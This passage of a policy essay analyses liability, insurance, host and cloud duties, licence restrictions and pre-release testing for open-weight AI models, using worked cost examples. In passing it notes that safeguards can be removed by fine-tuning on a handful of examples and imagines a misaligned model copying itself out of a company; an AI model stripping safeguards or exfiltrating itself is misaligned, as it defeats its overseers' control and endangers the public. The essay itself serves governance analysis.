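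Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain harms, mainly death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A bank that loses money in a cyberattack can't claim for the loss.

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Models already published there, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, probably remain under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly include software. The new rules could still cover a new product built on one of them. Member states must write the new directive into their own laws by the same date. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

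A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims who must still prove fault, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Someone injured by a non-commercial lab's model, or a company that loses money in an attack, must therefore rely on the member states' differing fault rules.

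## When the developer cannot pay for the harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to avoid harm only up to the amount it can pay. Someone who can't pay the full damages a court would award is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on what they do. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

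The problem also appears in the 5-point example, where a release adds a 1-in-60 chance of a $30bn disaster, or $500m of expected harm. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and has $2bn in assets.

Expected payment = $2bn × 1/60 = $33m

The developer gains $100m from publishing, so it still comes out $67m ahead, while society loses $200m. It also has little reason to make the model safer, because an $80m precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $250m but save the developer only about $17m.

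The developer would not choose to buy full insurance either. A fair premium for $30bn of cover would be $500m, and $467m of that would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which AI companies would go bankrupt if they owed $20bn in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid, though a large enough disaster would bankrupt even them. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not have paid. A start-up's valuation can overstate what victims would collect, because much of its value lies in know-how and in staff who can leave. Its finances can also change a great deal within a year.

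### Whether negligence works better

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability to a developer that might go bankrupt. Suppose a developer with less than $1tn in assets can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1tn with one release and $5tn with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might owe nothing if it took reasonable care.

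In the 5-point example, a $30m precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $17m under strict liability, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, the same precaution would save the full $33m if it satisfied a court that the developer had been careful, so the developer would buy it.

But even negligence liability can't give a developer a financial reason to spend more than it expects to lose. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5bn that faces a 2% chance of causing a $200bn catastrophe. Three safety programmes, costing $10m, $50m and $200m, would reduce that chance to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. The $50m programme could pay for itself if a court accepted it as reasonable care, but the $200m one could not, because a developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100m (2% of $5bn). Ramakrishnan nevertheless thinks negligence liability would give the developer a significant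 incentive to adopt either programme. For society, moving from the $50m programme to the $200m one would prevent $800m of expected harm for an extra $150m.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than a negligence rule does when precautions cost money, which is the opposite of Ramakrishnan's conclusion. Trout describes a related effect, in which precautions become cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt because the money it spends on them might otherwise go to victims. This effect is small for rare disasters. If the $80m precaution lowers the chance of disaster to 1 in 120, the effect reduces its cost to the developer by less than $1m.

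### How each remedy changes the sum

The table shows what a developer with $2bn would gain or lose by publishing under several remedies, assuming strict liability and fair premiums. In the 2-point case, the release adds a 1-in-150 chance of the same disaster.

| Remedy | 5 points: society loses $200m | 2 points: society gains $100m |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$67m | +$87m |
| $10bn of compulsory insurance | −$97m | +$20m |
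| $30bn of compulsory insurance | −$400m | −$100m |
| $2bn bond | +$67m | +$87m |
| Liability for a parent company with ample assets | −$400m | −$100m |
| Compensation fund with a fixed yearly levy | +$67m | +$87m |

If the developer must buy $10bn of insurance, the premium alone is about $167m in the 5-point case, so publishing is no longer profitable. The developer could also lose its remaining assets, which adds about $31m to its expected cost. In the 2-point case the premium is only $67m, and the worthwhile release goes ahead. Requiring full cover of $30bn would stop both releases, just as strict liability would if the developer could pay for all the harm.

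Insurance can also encourage care. If the insurer can check that the developer has taken the $80m precaution, it can cut the $167m premium by $83m, which is slightly more than the precaution costs.

Compulsory insurance may make developers less careful if the insurer can't check what precautions they take. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives an example in which someone with $50 might cause $100 of harm. A precaution costing $2.49 would lower the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the precaution reduces the person's expected loss by $2.50 (5% of $50), so it is just worth taking. If they must buy insurance from a company that can't see whether they took the precaution, taking it doesn't lower their premium. Paying the premium also leaves them with less than $50 to lose, so they skip the precaution.

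A bond is money that the developer deposits before release and loses if its model causes harm. The deposit stops the owners from taking that money out of the company before victims can claim it. But a $2bn bond doesn't change this developer's decision, because it already had $2bn to lose. A $10bn bond would stop the release, but only because the developer couldn't raise the money.

A large bond is therefore a crude remedy. Shavell's earlier paper describes a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. A rule requiring its owner to have $2m would exclude someone who could easily pay $100,000 for the risk. Similarly, a university might be able to afford the premium for a low-risk model but not a $10bn deposit. The state would also have trouble deciding when to return the deposit, since people might keep using copies of the model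 for years.

Making a parent company liable works if the parent has enough money and can control the developer. If Alibaba had to pay for harm from Qwen, for example, it couldn't limit its losses by moving the Qwen team into a small subsidiary. Outside investors are a harder case because they often can't see how careful a developer is. Shavell's later paper cites research showing that lenders who might be liable charge more for loans, which leaves the developer with less to lose and may make it less careful. Investors might also put their money into companies with few assets for victims to claim.

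A compensation fund helps victims but doesn't necessarily change what developers do. A levy that a developer owes whether or not it publishes won't affect its decision to publish. Even a $50m charge on each release would leave the developer $17m ahead in the 5-point case. To discourage risky releases, the fund would have to charge more for them, as an insurer would.

### Pricing a model that nobody can recall

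Insurers usually base prices on past losses, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, and the models change every few months. An insurer could still study how an accident might happen, test the model before release and refuse cover unless the developer takes certain precautions. Trout's example is insurers that sell cyber cover only to companies with strong login security. For an open-weight model, an insurer could require hostile fine-tuning tests or thorough filtering of the training data.

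Critics of this approach, Schwarcz and Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, point out that cyber insurers have struggled to measure the risk of individual companies. Trout accepts that AI insurers may have to rely on rough indicators, such as a developer's size and the industries that use its models, but argues that even rough premiums could discourage excessive activity. They could also discourage good releases. Suppose an insurer can't tell the 2-point release from the 5-point one, so it charges each the average premium for $10bn of cover:

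($67m + $167m) ÷ 2 = $117m

Each developer gains only $100m from publishing, so both keep their models closed, and society loses a release worth $100m.

The actual price could be much higher. Insurers told Trout that cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6–10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05–0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. At those annual rates, even four months of $10bn cover would cost $200m to $333m. That price would stop a release that added only half a percentage point of yearly risk, although society would gain $250m from it. Trout doubts that insurers would offer anything close to $10bn and expects the market to fail when a policy covers much more than $500m.

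Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1m, so the insurer expects to pay $10m a year. If the losses are independent, payouts will exceed $20m in fewer than one year in 500. But if all 1,000 companies use the same open-weight model, a single flaw could hit them all together. The insurer would then pay nothing in most years and $1bn in about one year in 100. The average is still $10m a year, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

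A closed model that many companies use has the same problem, but an insurer can require its developer to correct or withdraw a faulty version, and raise the premium next year if the developer is slow. This requirement is much less useful for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the faulty copies. The developer might also stop paying for insurance after a year while people still used the copies. A law could require the developer to buy several years of cover before release, but the insurer would have to set the price without knowing how strangers would modify the model.

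### Who would sell the cover

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for a few leading developers, with at least $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to make its parent more careful.

Since ordinary insurers might refuse to provide cover, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer that they owned together. They would share any money left over after claims, giving them all a reason to pay for safety research. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members to assess the risks. If the developers couldn't agree to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

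A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but Trout's proposal fits open-weight releases poorly because it covers only companies at the very frontier. It could miss many of the leading open-weight models, including those from smaller companies that are more likely to be judgment-proof. Including these companies would raise the cost of open release, although Trout suggests that the cover they must carry could depend on how much they do. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit from such a rule, though the company did not fund the research.

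### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Trout reports that insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen by 2025, such as those from false answers or copyright violations. Many of these policies didn't mention AI, so an insurer could argue that it had never agreed to cover such losses. But American courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour.

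As losses grew, more insurers began to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, to be used from January 2026. The exclusions don't distinguish between open and closed models. Some insurers had begun to offer policies that expressly covered AI risks, but these were still rare in late 2025.

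A company whose policy excludes AI has to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. That choice may encourage a bank to ask more questions before it installs an open-weight model, but it puts no direct pressure on a developer that gives the model away. Existing policies provide little protection against an AI catastrophe. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A foreign army's attack on a power grid could therefore fall under two exclusions.

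### Nuclear power and terrorism

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident. Operators must buy private insurance, set at $500m for each large plant since 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute afterwards, bringing the total available to about $16bn. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage itself, which could be far greater.

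*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for leading AI developers. They would have to insure against catastrophic losses and would be strictly liable up to a limit. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. Exclusive liability simplifies claims and avoids several companies each insuring the same risk.

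Exclusive liability, which makes only the operator liable, suits nuclear power because the operator controls its plant. After an open-weight release, hosts, modifiers and deployers have some of the best remaining opportunities to prevent harm. If only the original developer were liable, someone could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result without owing the victims anything. A better rule for open weights would leave these other parties liable for their own carelessness.

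Sharing the cost would also be harder with few developers. The nuclear pool has about 95 reactors, and their owners each pay roughly $160m per reactor after a very large accident. If ten AI developers had to raise $10bn, each would owe $1bn, and some might go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake.

Terrorism insurance is a different model. American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer this cover to commercial customers again and committed the government to sharing the cost of very large losses. Under the 2019 renewal, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, and the scheme covers up to $100bn of losses a year.

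This approach could help if an attacker used an untraceable copy of a model, because a business can claim on its own policy without finding out whose model it was. But the government must certify the attack as terrorism, so an ordinary cyber theft from a bank would not qualify. The scheme also doesn't charge AI developers for the risks they create. A better version for AI might follow Trout's suggestion that the government charge developers risk-based premiums to cover disasters too large for private insurers. Some of that money could pay for safety work.

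### Small, foreign and unknown developers

| Source of payment | Small laboratory | Foreign firm | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | Yes, if the law includes it and it can afford the premium | Only if a government can make it buy cover | No |
| Bond | Yes, but few could afford a large one | Only if a government can make it pay before release | No |
| Parent or investors | Only if they are liable and have enough money | Only if victims can reach their assets | No |
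| Industry compensation fund | Yes, if it covers non-members | Yes, if it covers non-members | Yes, if victims needn't identify the model |
| Victim's own insurance | Yes, if the policy covers the loss | Yes, if the policy covers the loss | Yes, if the policy covers the loss |

Compulsory insurance would work best for a known company with enough money to pay the premium. A university might have to keep a harmless model closed because no insurer would cover it at a reasonable price. The law could exempt low-risk models or have the government pay part of the premium, but regulators would still need a way to tell which models were low-risk.

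When the developer is unknown, only the measures in the last two rows would get victims any money. Shavell's earlier paper describes similar arrangements for drivers. People can insure themselves against being hit by an uninsured driver, and some places have public funds for victims who can't collect what a court has awarded them. An AI fund couldn't require a court award, because a victim who can't identify the developer has no one to sue. It would also have to decide whether an attacker had used AI at all. A hospital's own cyber policy could pay without settling that question, provided that the insurer hadn't added an AI exclusion.

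## Duties on hosts, cloud companies and modifiers

Even when nobody can find an attacker or make the developer pay, the attacker may have relied on a company that is easy to find, such as the website that stored the model or the cloud company that ran it. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, accountants and investment banks can be liable when a client defrauds investors.

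The threat of liability helps only if the wrongdoer needs the gatekeeper's assistance and has few other ways to get it, and the gatekeeper can recognise the wrong without too much effort or expense.

Even then, gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and they are paid by the clients they are supposed to watch. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) adds that it is hard to show that gatekeeper liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than direct liability does. This objection is serious for corporate fraud, where victims usually know which company lied to them. It is weaker when an attacker uses an untraceable private copy of a model, because direct liability then deters very few people.

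### Which gatekeepers an attacker needs

The table applies these conditions to a criminal who wants to use an open-weight model to break into a hospital's network.

| | Download platform | Cloud company that runs the model | Data centre that rents out chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker need it? | Only to get a first copy | Yes, for the largest models | Yes, for the largest models |
| Can it recognise the wrong? | It sees the file and its description, but not how people use it | It can monitor requests and answers | It sees who pays and how many chips they use, but usually not the requests |
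| Can the attacker go elsewhere? | Easily, since any copy will do | Yes, to a careless or foreign company | Yes, but only to others with enough chips |

The download platform is the weakest gatekeeper against this attacker. It is more useful against models with an obviously harmful purpose, because it can recognise them without knowing who will use them. A cloud company that runs models can do much more, but if it monitors customers by reading their requests, many of them lose some of the privacy they chose open weights to get.

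Cloud companies can also withdraw a faulty version of a misaligned model, which the developer can't do. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 10,000 organisations kept using a faulty open model after its fault became known on day 10. Suppose half of those 2,000 used it through cloud companies that replaced it that day:

10,000 × 10 + 1,000 × 355 = 455,000 days of exposure

That compares with 810,000 days without the replacement and 300,000 for the closed model. A duty to withdraw versions with known serious faults would also intrude less than monitoring, because the cloud company could comply without reading anyone's requests.

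To limit misuse, a government could borrow from money-laundering rules. Tuch discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers should report suspicious clients to a regulator and receive immunity if they act in good faith. Under such a rule, a cloud company would have to report a customer whose requests looked like attempts to break into a network, even if it couldn't prove a crime.

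It is hard to decide how far the immunity should go. If reporting protects a company from every later claim, the company has less reason to investigate further or cut the customer off. With narrower protection, the report may be used as evidence that the company knew of the danger. One compromise would be to protect companies that report unless they keep serving a customer after the regulator tells them to stop.

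### What hosts do now

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides 15 precautions among developers, modifiers, hosts and the makers of applications. The non-profit drew them up after a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. Developers are responsible for most of the work before release, including filtering the training data and testing. Modifiers should help with testing and try to preserve the original safeguards. Hosts should have clear rules about what they store, respond to reports and penalise users who break the rules.

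Several of these parties can act against the same harm. For example, to prevent fake sexual images, a developer can screen the training data, a modifier can add a filter, a host can remove models made for the purpose, and an application maker can let people report abuse. Partnership on AI warns that responsibilities may go unmet when so many parties share them. It also suggests that hosts could review some models' documentation before accepting them, but this would slow developers who publish frequent updates and might make the host more like a publisher.

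Hugging Face already has some of these rules. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* analyses the May 2026 version of the policy, which bans sexual material involving minors and allows staff to remove content or close accounts. Users must take steps to reduce risk before uploading anything that could help people generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Staff can also restrict models case by case, under a clause that ConductAtlas criticises for not defining its criteria. A milder option is to "unrank" content, which makes it less visible without deleting it.

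The site's documentation rules are less effective than they look. Its guidelines require a licence field for every model, according to ConductAtlas, but 15% of the 500 most-downloaded models had no explicit licence in January 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 4,077 models that did have permissive licence labels and reports that only 4.2% included the complete licence text.

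Developers can also gate a model on Hugging Face, so people must log in and accept the terms before downloading it. But an account proves little about who someone is, and one approved person can upload an ungated copy elsewhere. Partnership on AI notes that penalties based on logins work better against people who upload models than against people who download them.

Cloud companies can check identities more easily because their customers pay them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. These reports would not reveal an attacker who only wanted to run a finished model.

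Hosts don't always enforce their own rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. The models broke the site's content policy, and their file names made their purpose obvious. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that seven of nine image-editing tools tested by AI Forensics produced fake nudes without users having to bypass safeguards. Hugging Face could have found the celebrity models easily, so liability might have given it a useful incentive to enforce its policy.

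Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93bn. Nvidia promises to keep the site, which hosts more than 3 million models, open to the entire AI ecosystem. Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue told CNBC that his team would continue to run an "independently neutral platform", DW reports. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) describes a debate over whether the site will start to favour Nvidia's hardware.

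Nvidia has another conflict of interest that may matter more for people outside the industry. It sells chips to people who run models, so removing a popular model could reduce its sales. But Nvidia can also afford careful moderation and large damages, so liability is a more credible threat to it than to a small independent host.

### Licences that restrict use

A use-restricting licence lets people download and change a model but prohibits certain uses, such as surveillance or weapons development. It may also require anyone who publishes a modified version to keep the restrictions. Examples include Meta's Llama licence and the Open Responsible AI Licences, which Hugging Face promotes, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

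Most popular models have no acceptable-use policy, meaning a list of prohibited uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 106 had such a policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention it, so many users may never see it.

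A developer can try to enforce a restriction on how its weights are used through copyright or through a contract. Copyright would be more powerful because it can bind people who never dealt with the developer. Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, but Chae and colleagues think it is unlikely to, because copyright requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights during training. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, says that weights are basically data and contain no copyrightable work. If he is right, a developer can't use copyright in the weights to stop someone from copying them for a prohibited purpose.

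A contract binds only those who agree to it. Someone who clicks to accept the terms before downloading a model has probably agreed, but American courts are sceptical about terms that users could find only by following a link, and someone who gets the file from a friend hasn't agreed to anything. A separate use policy may also conflict with the model's own licence. Apache 2.0, for example, grants broad rights to use a model, which are hard to reconcile with a list of prohibited uses.

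These licences therefore burden careful companies more than criminals. A criminal willing to attack a hospital won't worry about breaking a licence, but a company's lawyers may reject a model because its restrictions are hard to interpret. Partnership on AI warns that this could push users towards models with fewer restrictions and reduce investment in the safest ones.

Some of the industry is moving towards simpler licence terms. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence that covers patents, databases and trade secrets as well as copyright, and Nvidia is adopting it. The licence makes users' rights clearer but does nothing to prevent misuse.

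### How restrictions disappear

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied what happens to restrictions as people build new models from old ones. They collected records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and one made from it. They then searched the licences for ethical restrictions using a program that was correct on 95% of a test set of 200 licences.

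The team started with 1,916 original models that had ethical restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A step might be further training, compression, or merging two models. The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps. If every original model has a restriction, the share left after *h* steps is roughly:

0.5^(h/1.31)

That gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five.

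Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public records were sufficient to determine what restrictions applied. They were sufficient for 38% of models one step from the original, 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share first falls below 20% there. But the evidence was already missing or unclear for 62% of models at one step, so the term makes the early steps sound better than they are.

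Licence restrictions lasted better in ordinary software than in models. Among Python software packages, an index of how restrictive licences were fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps and then roughly levelled off. A software package usually names the other packages it needs, so people can trace them. Someone who fine-tunes a model gets its abilities automatically but has to copy the restrictions separately. The comparison is only approximate, because the Python index measured how strict the licences were, not whether they banned harmful uses.

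In simulations, automatically copying a parent model's restrictions didn't move the horizon when fewer than half of the models with unclear licences were covered. Many models had no ancestor with a clear licence to copy. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% coverage and 19.8 at 75%. But the simulation treated models of unknown origin as restricted, which makes the records complete but not necessarily correct.

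Licence restrictions also disappear when people build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of moves from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for machine learning survived only 4.2% of such moves. These studies are strong evidence that a host can't rely on licence labels to determine what people may do with a model. They didn't measure misuse, however, and a missing label doesn't cancel any existing legal duty.

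### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as preparing technical documentation and a summary of the training data. A modifier takes on these duties only after a significant change. As a guide, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider if its further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The modifier's duties cover only the modification.

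Suppose that the university in the earlier example fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters to diagnose rare diseases. The original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the university adds 100 million. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and token:

Original training = 6 × 70bn × 15tn = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Threshold = one third of that = 2.1 × 10²⁴

University's training = 6 × 70bn × 100m = 4.2 × 10¹⁹

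The university would need to use 50,000 times as much training compute to become a provider under this test. If it couldn't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that posed systemic risk. The university would be far below both thresholds. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, might still apply to it.

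Someone who removed the same model's refusals by training it on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would reach one ten-millionth of the threshold. A company that trained the model on 6 trillion tokens of harmless text in other languages would cross the threshold and become a provider.

The test makes sense for documentation, because someone who does extensive further training knows things about the model that the original developer doesn't. It works badly for safety because, as Gomes notes, removing safeguards can take as few as ten training examples and less than $0.20. A better safety rule would require anyone who publishes a modified version to run a short check for weakened safeguards, however little computing they used. Small modifiers could afford this if the original developer supplied the check.

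The original developer's duties don't fill the gap. The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers have trouble monitoring open-weight models after release, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). It encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. Warnings won't stop a malicious modifier, and a careless one may ignore them.

### Mirrors, lawful models and small hosts

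When one site removes a model, users may upload it to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* reports that users had uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. More may exist on other sites or private disks.

Copies that remain after a model is removed are a much bigger problem for some harms than for others. Removing an image model may deter many people who would have used it casually, even if a determined person can still find a copy. But one skilled person with a private copy may be enough to carry out a biological or cyber attack.

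Gatekeepers may also remove too much. Suppose Hugging Face screens 3 million models and 3,000 of them are seriously harmful. Its software detects 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

Harmful models flagged = 3,000 × 0.90 = 2,700

Lawful models flagged = 2,997,000 × 0.02 = 59,940

The software flags 22 lawful models for every harmful one. Checking every flagged model by hand at $50 each would cost about $3.1m. A host that must pay for harm from models it misses, but loses little by deleting lawful ones, may delete every flagged model instead. CDT (2012), a paper from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, argues more generally that the risk of liability discourages intermediaries from carrying users' content. The deleted models might include ones that security teams need. Hugging Face needed such a model after its own break-in.

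Case-by-case decisions can also be inconsistent. Hugging Face removed models that generated songs in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, but kept similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Giving lawful uploaders a right to appeal and requiring hosts to publish their reasons would help uploaders challenge such decisions.

Screening is especially expensive for small hosts, because they have to pay for software and reviewers no matter how few models they store. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argues that someone with a family blog shouldn't have the same responsibilities as a site with millions of visitors. But if small hosts had no duties, people could use them to store whatever the large sites removed.

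A reasonable compromise is to make large hosts screen uploads and small ones act only after someone reports a dangerous model. Europe already has a similar notice-and-takedown rule for unlawful content. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from many claims over other people's content, even after a warning, so Congress might have to change the law first. Neither screening nor takedown removes private copies. A commercial host may separately face product liability.

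### Hardware for the largest models

Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't stop someone who already has the file, but most people would still have to rent the 64 or more chips needed to run Kimi K3. If a misaligned model of that size copied itself out of a company, the copy would need similar hardware.

Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, so rules in those two countries would cover roughly 90% of it. But an attacker could still run several copies of Kimi K3 on a few hundred chips in a country without such rules. Export controls could make those chips harder to obtain.

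Strict rules could also drive away ordinary customers. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where their activity is harder to monitor. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more of them where auditors can check what they do. That seems plausible for universities and small companies, but a criminal would have little reason to accept monitoring in return for a discount.

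Duties on cloud companies will also become less useful as smaller models catch up with larger ones. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on home computers. If smaller models keep catching up at the pace Epoch AI found in 2025, cloud checks would give hospitals and software companies a year or less to prepare.

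## Testing and permission before release

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, which is a good reason to control it in advance. Before release, the developer holds every copy, and a single decision can still prevent the harm. Hosts and cloud companies can act only after the model is published. Damages also come afterwards, and victims may never collect them if they can't identify the model or its developer can't pay.

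### Why testing first matters more for open weights

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its new model adds 0.5 or 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of the $30bn disaster in the earlier example, and the two are equally likely. Releasing the model is worth $250m to society in the first case and −$200m in the second. If the developer publishes the weights without finding out, the expected value is:

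½ × $250m − ½ × $200m = $25m

A perfectly reliable test would let it publish only in the first case, which raises the expected value to ½ × $250m, or $125m.

If the developer instead offers the same model as a closed service, with the same benefits and risks, it can launch immediately, monitor the model's use, and withdraw it after 12 days if it proves dangerous. Those 12 days are a tenth of the four months before a rival catches up, so the loss from a dangerous model is only $20m, and launching without a test is worth $115m.

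Testing also takes time. If the model's benefits last only until the rival catches up, a 30-day test uses up a quarter of them.

| | Open weights | Closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | $25m | $115m |
| Release after an instant test | $125m | $125m |
| Release after a 30-day test | $94m | $94m |

With these invented numbers, the 30-day test is well worth the delay for open weights. It would still be worth $45m if it missed 40% of dangerous models and wrongly stopped 20% of safe ones. For the closed service, the test costs more than it saves, but that result depends on the developer noticing the danger within 12 days and little harm happening before then. If one user could start a pandemic in the first week, the closed model would need a test too.

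### Four strengths of control

Governments can control a release in four main ways, which differ in what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Control | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plan, its test results or both | The developer can release the model |
| Compulsory testing | Test the model, or let others test it, before release | The developer can release the model after the tests, whatever they show |
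| Power to block | Obey if an official or a court forbids the release | The developer can release the model |
| Licensing | Get permission before release | The developer can't release the model |

Disclosing test results takes little effort. Hospitals and software companies can use the results to prepare, and victims can use them as evidence of negligence. Compulsory testing ensures that there are results, but it doesn't by itself stop a dangerous release, because a developer can publish alarming results and the weights on the same day.

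The power to block a release helps with open weights only if the authority learns of the danger before publication, so it needs to be combined with compulsory testing. The authority can still suspend a closed model after release, but such an order would not reach weights that have already been published. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

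The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. If this requirement covered copies on other people's computers, it would effectively ban open release.

Licensing protects best against an irreversible mistake because the model stays private until an official approves it. The same requirement can stop good releases, since an official who approves a dangerous model will take the blame for a disaster, while few people will notice what they lost when the official delays a safe one.

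### Amodei's proposal and the case against it

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He welcomed industry proposals to apply such tests wherever a model was made and to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones and whether developers can reduce the danger.

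The guest essay that AI Frontiers published in August 2025 makes the opposing case. Many rules exempt small or cheap models but impose heavy, unclear duties on any model above a threshold. A closed developer can show reasonable care by monitoring its users and closing accounts, but an open developer can't, and it has little guidance on what else a regulator or court would accept. It may therefore keep its open models behind the frontier, leaving everyone else dependent on a few companies for the best AI. The essay recommends that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when good evidence shows an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

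However, the essay would accept a rule requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI, and document their reasons for releasing the model. It therefore agrees with Amodei about testing more than its tone suggests. The harder disagreement is about what to do when the results are unclear. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from a Brussels think tank, puts the burden of proof on the developer, which should release a model openly only if there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks.

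The essay's description of the danger is out of date. It claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox have since disproved this for cyberattacks, though it may still be true for biological weapons, where most of the evidence comes from written tests. The essay also demands strong evidence before any restriction. That standard suits products that a company can recall, but the strongest evidence of harm from open weights may arrive only after their release, which is irreversible.

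Thresholds don't explain why open models trail closed ones today. The leading open models are Chinese, no American law requires permission to publish weights, and OpenAI and Google have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed. The essay's argument about vague duties is more convincing, because an open-weight developer has fewer ways to protect itself after release. A rule that listed the required tests would worry the developer less than a general duty to prevent catastrophe.

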